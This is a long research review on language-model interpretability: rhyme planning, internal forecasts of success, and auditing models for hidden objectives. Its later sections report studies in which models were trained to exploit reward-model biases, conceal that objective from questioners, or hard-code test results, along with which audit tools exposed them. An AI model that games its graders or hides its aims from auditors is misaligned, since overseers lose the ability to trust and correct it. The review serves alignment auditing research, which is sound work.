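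Ordinary training may give language models little reason to plan. A model in training sees the correct preceding words regardless of what it would have written, so even if it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text supplies the "an" that comes before it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this help, so it might encourage more planning.

### Where the rhyme can be read and where the model uses it

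Claude represented its planned rhyme words at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Individual features show the same difference. Gemma 2 9B has a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and is also active at the line break after such a word, but not at the end of the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature that is inactive at the line break.

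In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. Maar and colleagues measured their contribution by giving those heads the activations they would have had under steering and leaving the rest of the network alone. After a first line ending in "brick", the unsteered model preferred "every trick" to "sun and rain". The difference between the scores of the two continuations, counted in favour of "sun and rain", was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The heads therefore account for

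(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 89%

of the effect. In three other couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. Both heads read from the last word as well as the line break, so the line break isn't the only source.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish two things researchers might mean by finding a plan. A position holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the later rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

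In tests on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, they clearly outperformed probes at the next position. On ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency. So when the models write couplets, they gather information at the line break about the coming rhyme.

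Most of them don't appear to use it there. The table shows how often the model adopted the other poem's rhyme when Ma and Rui swapped the activations at every layer:

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, swapping a single layer at the last word worked throughout the network, even at late layers, when the line break should already have gathered information about the original rhyme. This suggests that the copy at the line break has little influence. A failed swap alone would not establish this, because it could just mean that the model has a second copy of the rhyme.

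In Gemma 3 27B, swaps at the last word work in early layers but lose their effect around layer 30, just as swaps at the line break begin to work. Swapping at the line break in the best single layer redirected 63% of the couplets. Ma and Rui traced the transfer from the last word to the line break to five attention heads, which attend from the line break to the last word. Changing only the information these heads carried between the two positions redirected 57% of the couplets, while changing randomly chosen heads redirected none. As a further control, they replaced the last word's activations in two models with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence, and neither replacement produced the other rhyme.

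The main weakness is the small sample of five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each. At the best layer, the success rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. However, steering vectors built from many more prompts showed the same pattern in the three largest models. The prompts for the swaps also supplied the first few words of the second line, and Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so these experiments test forward planning but provide little evidence about backward planning.

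### Changing the plan or changing the first line

Maar and colleagues count successful steering at the last word as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui describe the same kind of result as the model repeatedly referring back to the rhyme word. Their description is safer because steering would also work on a model that improvises. If a swap replaces "fright" with "fear" in the model's record of the first line, a model with no plan will use that record to choose a last word that rhymes with "fear". Similarly, the maze mouse did not need a new goal to walk to a square where its network registered cheese.

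A swap at the line break is harder to explain by the rhyming sound alone, since the line break has no sound. But the five heads in Gemma 3 27B may only copy the rhyming sound from one position to the next. To show that the model has planned a specific word, researchers need to change that word while keeping the rhyming sound the same.

Maar and colleagues steered Gemma towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between sounds. Claude's "green" lines are stronger evidence that a model plans a specific word. If the injected feature had only altered Claude's record of the first line's sound, there would be no reason for Claude to end on "green" rather than another word with the new sound.

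Results from smaller models also support distinguishing planning from looking back. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that encoded "habit" early and that, when suppressed, changed the next word, changed at least one word on the way to "habit", and removed "habit" from the line. They found none, and features that promote "habit" mattered only at the final step.

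In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a larger test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one task, Gemma 2 2B had to write the last line of a four-line poem. Injecting "around" at the preceding line break made it the first word of the last line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", in a poem that called for a rhyme with "about". In Claude's published lines, by contrast, the injected word comes at the end, after words that suit it.

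Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, so the search could have missed features that represent a plan in some other form. A second experiment on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by not using features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and swapped all the activations at the line break that followed. The fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that chance could easily produce. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, but swapping them had no clear effect on the rhyme.

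Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not a refutation of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger than any of the models tested, and the only open models with a strong effect at the line break have 9 and 27 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B shows no such effect. Jacopin also points out that the results can't be compared exactly, because the Claude study doesn't report the strength of its steering or how often the injected words would have appeared without it.

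### From a target to a purpose

Even if researchers could read and replace every planned word, each word would be a target for only one line. Claude plans "rabbit" because someone asked for a couplet, and it will plan something else in the next one. "Do what the user asked", "please the user" and "continue the text in the most likely way" all lead to "rabbit", so researchers can't use the planned word to distinguish between these candidate objectives.

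The interventions on Claude give mixed evidence about whether anything more general than the planned word guided the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude found another word that rhymed, which suggests it was aiming for a rhyme and not just for "rabbit". But "habit" was already active at the line break, so Claude may simply have used the next available candidate. When they injected "green", Claude wrote a good line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme. Whatever had led Claude to look for rhymes did not correct the non-rhyming target, although a strong enough injection might have overridden such a correction.

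The studies of open models mostly found separate planning mechanisms in different tasks, whereas we might expect a shared representation if models chose these targets to serve one general purpose. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in Qwen-3 as piecemeal. Features for a planned word often activate features that prepare for it, but a model may do this when writing "an accountant" and not when writing a couplet. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, the attention heads that carried rhymes contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B switches between planning and improvising even within a single programming task.

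These tasks may be too simple to involve a general purpose. A better test would use two candidate objectives that lead to different targets. Suppose a user asks for an honest couplet about a dull poem, and the first line is "I sat and read your poem last night". A model that aims to be honest might plan to end the second line with "trite", while one that aims to please might plan "delight". Both words rhyme with "night", so the need to rhyme wouldn't explain the model's choice. The same two objectives would also lead to different verdicts on a user's faulty code.

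Researchers could then look for a representation that is active before the model settles on a target in either task. If editing it changed the planned rhyme from "trite" to "delight" and the planned verdict on the code from "broken" to "fine", it might help select targets. It could represent the aim of pleasing the user, or only a preference for positive words. To distinguish these, researchers could make a request that requires a harsh word to please the user, such as a couplet mocking a rival's poem. A representation of pleasing the user should promote "trite" there, while a preference for positive words should still promote "delight".

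The representation would also have to persist when the request is reworded, and select a new target when researchers block the first one. To find it, researchers may have to start from something other than a single word, as Lindsey and colleagues did, because a general objective may not be apparent in any one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion.

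## Predictions of success inside language models

A planned rhyme word is a target for one line. A value-like internal estimate of how well the answer will turn out might be a more general sign of a model's objective. The model could form this estimate as soon as it has processed a question and update it as it generates the answer. A researcher who could read the estimate might investigate which outcomes raise it.

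Probes provide the simplest evidence that such estimates exist. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations after it had read a trivia question but before it had written anything, and trained linear probes on them to predict whether the answer would be correct. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and their scores correlated strongly with whether a model replied "I don't know".

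A probe might predict success by picking up superficial signs that a question is hard. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compares a probe with prompt length as predictors of success on programming tasks. The probe had an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and guessing gives 0.5. The experimenters had already removed the linear effect of length from the activations, so the probe must have used something else, but that could be one of the many other clues to difficulty.

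Predictions of success may also be harder to read in models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a non-linear one on GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting.

### Training a probe on correct answers

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained their probe with temporal-difference learning. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is how much better or worse things look after a step than the previous forecast implied:

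δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is any reward received at that step, and V(s) and V(s′) are the forecasts before and after it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and then finds a substitution that raises it to 75%. It has received no reward yet, so with γ = 1 the TD error is 0 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. If a slip in the next paragraph cuts the chance to 20%, the TD error is −0.55.

Xu and colleagues' probe is a small network that turns the activations at one layer into a forecast. They set the reward to 1 if the model's final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, then trained the probe to minimize the squared TD errors. This trained each forecast to match the next one, and the last forecast to match the reward.

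They think this makes the probe less likely to rely on fixed features of the question than if it were trained directly on the result. But they mostly tested it at the end of the question, when the model had only the question to work from. Across four models and two benchmarks, the probe's average AUC there was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. Question length did better than the probe in two of the eight comparisons.

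### Forecasting from 1% of the activations

Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates, the individual numbers that make up a layer's activations, by how much weight the probe gave them. The AUC stayed about the same when they kept only the top 1%, which they call value neurons.

They offer two reasons to expect this. One is that the chance of success is a single number. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a correct answer given the activations h are

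P(correct | h) / P(wrong | h) = [p(h | correct) / p(h | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)].

If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 3 to 1 before we see its activations h. If those activations are half as likely before a correct answer as before a wrong one, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. The activations affect the forecast only through this ratio, so a few coordinates of h could encode it.

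The other reason is that networks may give a frequently useful feature its own coordinate instead of spreading it over many. Xu and colleagues present both arguments as motivation, not proof.

The pruning result shows that 1% of the coordinates are enough for a forecast of this quality, but the other 99% may also contain the information. If many coordinates contained noisy copies of the same estimate, a well-chosen 1% would do nearly as well as all of them. Researchers could test this by training a new probe on the other 99% and checking whether its forecasts are worse.

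### What happens without these coordinates

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value coordinates to zero, one layer at a time, in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that had undergone further reinforcement learning. They measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it normally scores 75.2%:

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
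| Chosen by the value probe | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Chosen at random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

The value coordinates clearly matter for solving maths problems. But a model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to add and multiply, so an accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the ablation broke something more basic.

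Xu and colleagues also tested factual recall to check whether zeroing the value coordinates damaged the model more generally. Zeroing them in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500 and 40.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another. They suggest that the coordinates may be specifically related to reward.

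The length of the answers could also explain the contrast. If the ablation added a 3% risk at every step of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong, a one-step answer would avoid such mistakes 97% of the time, but a 23-step solution would avoid them only about half the time, which is roughly the drop on MATH500. Ablating layer 2 also did the least damage to maths, so accuracy on the factual questions might have fallen more if the researchers had ablated layer 5.

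Xu and colleagues name two further confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those with unusually large activations. Zeroing a very large activation changes the input to every later layer, so it could severely impair the model regardless of what that activation encodes.

Xu and colleagues partly address the problem of size with four more controls, based on parts of language models known for extreme values or outsized influence. The most damaging control lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, far less than intervening on the value coordinates did. However, these controls cover only layer 2, and none pairs each value coordinate with one of matching size. They describe their interventions as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence", which seems right.

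The same confound affects another of their findings. When they trained a probe on the original Qwen-2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning, over 40% of the probe's top 1% of coordinates were also in the top 1% for the retrained model, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The forecast may therefore come from ordinary training on text. But if the probes tend to select large coordinates, and these stay large during further training, that alone would make the overlap high.

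### Coordinates that track surprise

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each one. They used the share of correct answers as the chance of success at that point, and the change from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. They then trained a second probe to predict the TD errors above 0.3 in size.

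The paper calls the coordinates this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells thought to signal errors in predicted reward. In its examples, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake. The relationship is much looser overall. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions and the measured errors had an average rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

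The signal was still useful. When the probe chose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. However, the researchers used the signal to choose between paragraphs, and the model itself may not use it that way.

### Tracking someone else's rewards

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already found similar signals in Llama 3 70B. For every layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a set of features, few of which are active at once. They compared these features with the TD errors of a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm.

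In one task, Llama made two left-or-right choices in a row and then received a reward that depended on both. With practice, it often learned the best route. One of its internal features had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of a temporal-difference learning algorithm, accounting for about a third of their variation. Switching this feature off made Llama choose worse, but its choices didn't become less like the algorithm's when an unrelated feature was switched off.

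The other two tasks are more informative about objectives. In one, Llama was given the moves and rewards of another agent, which was learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid, and predicted that agent's next move. Features in Llama correlated with the agent's TD errors at 0.75 or higher. Predicting the moves did not require Llama to have the agent's rewards as its own objective.

The last task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of places visited on a random walk through a network and predicted the next one. A feature again tracked TD errors (correlation 0.60), but these were errors in predicting which places would come up later. When Demircan and colleagues switched this feature off, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. A TD-like signal can therefore help a model make predictions without measuring anything the model is trying to obtain.

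### Does the model act on its forecast?

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that these forecasts have no causal role. Their probe used activations at the end of a model's written reasoning to predict whether its answer was wrong, with an AUC of 0.95 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then tried to use this signal to improve answers. Removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in their main test, and asking the model to revise suspect answers made little difference or did harm. Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero at one setting.

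They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But these experiments tested whether the signal can make a model better at maths, and a causal signal might not do that. If a model uses an estimate of success, we would expect changing that estimate to affect whether the model carries on or tries something else.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a vector in Qwen3-8B's activations that affects the model's predictions of its own success. They wrote conversations in which a model had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user replied +1 or −1. To compute the vector, they took the average activations just after the model had satisfied the rule and subtracted the average from just before. On competition maths problems, adding the vector made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to predict that its answer would be correct. Subtracting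 it had the opposite effects.

The vector influenced only some kinds of choice. When Jiang and colleagues used it to raise the value of an option listed in the user's message, the model was no more likely to pick that option. They infer that the vector reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action, not the value it assigns to a word.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) directly examined choices between actions. In one task, three language models had to find a goal on a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. A linear probe predicted how far from the goal each possible move would leave the model, given what it had seen. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. Treating the decoded values as the model's preferences would have given the wrong prediction in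 all of these situations.

Steering along the probe's directions had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues got better results, particularly in later layers, with an edit built from the changes in activations that accompany a change in value. It raised the weakest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. In the grid task, however, they obtained those changes by marking a square as blocked or free. The edit may therefore have changed where the model represented walls, just as edits to the maze mouse may have changed where it represented cheese.

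### Predicting an outcome without pursuing it

Even if a probe predicted correct answers perfectly, it would not establish the model's objective. Xu and colleagues chose correctness as the reward and trained their probe to predict it. They could have used the same temporal-difference learning to predict any other outcome, such as whether the answer contains the digit 7 or is more than 500 words long. A probe could probably predict length quite well from the activations, but few people would conclude that the model's objective is to write long answers.

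The experimenters therefore choose the reward when they train a supervised value probe. Exact values can reveal an agent's reward when the agent itself uses those values, but the same calculation on this probe would only return the 1s and 0s that the experimenters supplied. The probe shows that the model's activations contain information about its chance of being correct. This doesn't show that the model aims to be correct, because a model that aimed to be wrong could use the same information.

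Xu and colleagues' theoretical motivation doesn't close this gap. They point out that for an ideal agent that maximises reward but keeps some randomness in its choices,

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ,

where τ sets the amount of randomness. A capable policy might therefore contain information about value. But the equation connects the policy to the values of the reward it is optimal for. To apply it to correctness, one would have to assume that the model already maximises correctness. The right-hand side is also an advantage divided by τ, and advantages leave the shaping ambiguity in place.

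Researchers can weaken the presupposition by building a signal in one setting and then looking for what raises it in another. Jiang and colleagues did this with 50 copies of Qwen3-8B that they trained to pick a particular word from a list. They took the value vector from the guessing game, so it was built without information about which word the training favoured. That word had the highest value of the four or five options 21% of the time before training, which is about chance, and 36% of the time afterwards. The signal reflected some of the new preference, but it would still have identified the wrong word in nearly two-thirds of cases.

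*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes another general signal of this kind. The experimenters rewarded and punished models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations, then extracted a vector for each outcome. Steering with the punishment vector made models backtrack, refuse and express uncertainty on unrelated tasks, even models that had never been trained on the maze. If one signal rises whenever things go well for whatever goal the model currently has, its level can't identify the goal. Researchers would have to vary the outcome and observe how the signal changes.

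### Setting rival rewards against each other

Correct answers usually please both graders and users, so a probe trained on any one of these outcomes will partly predict the others. To separate them, researchers need cases where they conflict. Suppose the correct answer to a maths question is 12, the grader's answer key mistakenly says 15, and the user expects 10. The prompt contains clues to both the key and the user's view. Separate probes, trained on other conflicts of this kind, might read the following forecasts:

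| Answer | Correct | Approved by the grader | Liked by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

All three forecasts can exist in the same model, so finding them doesn't reveal which one guides its answer. Suppose the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of the forecasts, with weights of 0.7 on approval, 0.2 on correctness and 0.1 on the user's reaction. The answer 15 then scores 0.56 and the answer 12 scores 0.27, so the model answers 15.

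If researchers swap the approval forecasts for 12 and 15, the scores become 0.21 for 15 and 0.62 for 12, and the model changes its answer from 15 to 12. Swapping the correctness forecasts instead leaves 15 ahead. A model with the weights on approval and correctness reversed answers 12 at first and switches to 15 only when researchers swap the correctness forecasts. A model that puts most of its weight on pleasing the user answers 10 before and after either swap, and changes its answer only when researchers edit the forecast of what the user will like.

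The edits would have to be selective. A model might treat the answer key as evidence about the right answer, so changing its forecast of approval could also change its forecast of correctness. Researchers should therefore read all three probes after each edit. If the model's answer doesn't change, the forecast could still matter, since Luo and colleagues found that editing along a probe's direction may do little even when another edit works. It would help to run the test on models deliberately given beliefs about graders that conflict with their beliefs about users, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

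The comparison would also cover only the rewards that someone thought to label. If a model's main objective were to finish quickly, it might choose whichever answer took the least work, and none of the three edits would reliably change its choice. Researchers would then have reason to doubt all three candidate objectives, but they would have to think of another candidate before they could train a probe for it.

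## A language model trained to hide an objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could discover an objective without knowing what to look for. They planted one in a language model, trained the model to conceal it, and asked four teams to find it.

The planted objective was to get high scores from flawed reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers often use its scores as the reward when they train a language model on human feedback. If a reward model scores some kinds of answer too highly, a language model can earn more reward by giving those answers even when nobody wants them.

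### Teaching a model to exploit its graders

Marks and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that planned "rabbit". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with some changes and released the result. The training had three stages:

1. The model learned about 52 biases of reward models from synthetic documents, which credit the discovery to an Oxford study. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and mark down health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
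2. The model learned to exploit the biases. In the Llama version, an answer's reward was the number of relevant biases it exploited, so a soup recipe that included chocolate and said to simmer for "10.0 minutes" could score 2. The researchers trained Llama to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones.
3. The model learned to hide what it was doing. Another model tried to extract confessions, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer evasive replies to revealing ones.

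The last stage fits the planted objective. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training on human feedback may have affected the model's behaviour. A model whose objective is to get high scores would therefore have a reason to avoid such admissions.

Before the third stage, when a user asked Llama why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, its answer cited a bias in reward models. After that stage, its answer to the same question was that the format was helpful. The rate at which it revealed its hidden objective fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

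### One objective or many habits?

The researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, but not necessarily what it had learned. It might have learned to seek high scores from reward models, to do whatever the documents describe, or to exhibit each bias as a separate habit.

To test whether the model had learned a separate habit for each bias, both groups left five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these five but had not practised exploiting them. After the second stage, Llama exploited both the 46 practised biases and the five held-out ones more often. Separate habits would not explain the increase on the held-out biases.

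The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less often than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that the training data still included some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the answer ignored it. Both versions had been trained on the same documents, so learning which answers reward models supposedly score highly was not enough to make the model write such answers consistently.

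The held-out biases can't be used to tell whether the model wants to please reward models or just do what the documents describe, because the documents describe all of those biases. A second test used preferences that the documents never mention. The model read a news article that attributed one of these preferences, such as liking bullet points, either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that wanted to please reward models should adopt the preference mainly when the article attributed it to them.

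In the original Claude model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for Claude than for Llama, which may only have learned to act on the biases in its documents.

### What the auditors had to find

Three of the four teams identified the hidden objective. This was harder than noticing a single odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in soup, because they had to find the one motivation behind dozens of behaviours with no obvious connection, including some that involved decimal points and film recommendations.

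Anthropic's later paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describes an AI agent that audited the model by talking to it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this auditing game to develop the agents, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

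Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both important for success. In one investigation, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. This revealed the habit but not the reason for it. The reason is in the training documents, which explicitly describe what reward models rate highly.

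Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game in earlier experiments did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviours to the training data. These successes are evidence that auditors can find an explanation that someone has written down and trained the model on. If reinforcement learning produced an objective by accident, the training data might not contain such an explanation.

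Could conversation have been enough? In ordinary conversation, the model hid its objective well. But Marks and colleagues also had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations did. If samples are independent, the chance of at least one revealing message in 100 is

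1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ = 70%,

and the chance of at least one revealing continuation in 20 is 91%. An auditor would still have to recognise the clue among many uninformative samples. Neither method worked on Llama after its concealment training.

### Finding a feature without naming it first

A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a set of features, can help an auditor who has no candidate objective in mind. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so the auditor can try to work out what the active ones have in common.

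Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used this method on Llama after its concealment training:

1. They ran Llama on the conversations from the second stage of its training and recorded its activations at the marker that opens its turn.
2. They added up each feature's activity over all the conversations and examined the 20 most active features.
3. They looked at where these features were active within Llama's answers. One feature responded where Llama exploited a bias, such as when it wrote unnecessary decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote.
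4. They ran Llama on the synthetic documents. The same feature responded to mentions of the Oxford study and to descriptions of the biases.
5. They checked what the feature responded to in the original Llama. It was most active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, but also on text about machine learning.

Step 3 shows an auditor that behaviours with nothing obvious in common may share a cause, which is hard to learn from conversation. Step 4 suggests what the cause is, but an auditor would need the documents for this step. Without them, a feature for technical text would be unlikely to make an auditor think of reward models.

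The researchers also knew the answer when they picked this feature out of the 20, and they say they don't know whether it would have helped an audit team. But their result is more encouraging than the original audit in one respect, because the sparse autoencoder for Llama had not been trained on the synthetic documents about the planted topic, whereas Marks and colleagues' had.

Another way to search is to compare replies in which the model conceals its objective with replies in which it confesses. The forum post *When are concealment features learned* reports such a comparison on 3,573 pairs of replies from the Llama project. Forty-three features were consistently more active during concealment. Of the four that the post examines more closely, one is for appreciative deflection and another is for boilerplate self-description. Features like these may only reflect how evasive replies sound.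 They could help an auditor notice that the model is hiding something, but not identify what it is hiding.

### Internal tools against behavioural ones

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

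An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess captured the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% succeeded. The three best tools were all behavioural, and each used another model to generate a wide range of prompts:

| Behavioural tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
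| Having it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its reply for it | 51.6% |

Without the generated prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary conversation, so much of the gain came from trying many inputs.

The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, a version of the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. Their average effect, compared with ordinary conversation, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

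| Behaviour planted through | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

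Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. Through conversation, the investigator found one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It found it in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write user messages exposed the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts. In these messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

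The results of this comparison depend on the investigator as well as the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The investigator saw the sparse autoencoder's features for competitive programming but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might learn more from the same features.

Behavioural tools may lose their advantage, because they work best on models that can be made to talk about themselves. Having a model continue plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time when the behaviour had been planted through documents, but on the hardest models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism (2026)* also found that the more often a model stated its planted bias, the more likely behavioural audits were to succeed, with a correlation of 0.79.

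*Pando (2026)* controls for this by varying whether models explain themselves truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. With truthful explanations, questioning the model did at least as well as every internal method. When explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution stood out. This method estimates how much each part of the input affects the output.

AuditBench also tests something easier than finding an objective. One of its models gets more excitable as a conversation goes on, and an auditor only has to notice this. Marks and colleagues' auditors had to explain why their model behaved oddly.

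### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added the activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

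The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that v is neither too large nor too small relative to the oracle's own activation. The oracle was trained to answer questions about a model's instructions, to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The oracle was then tested on models trained to keep three kinds of secret. One set had learned to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. It matched or beat the best behavioural methods on two of the three kinds.

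*Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* warns that an oracle may also succeed by reconstructing the text behind the activations and answering from that. An auditor would then learn little from the oracle that isn't in the transcript. This is less of a concern for the secret words, which did not appear in the prompts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words without needing a question. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed versions whose descriptions contain fewer false claims, and found that training these autoencoders for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

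Tools of this kind did not help when nobody had planted the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

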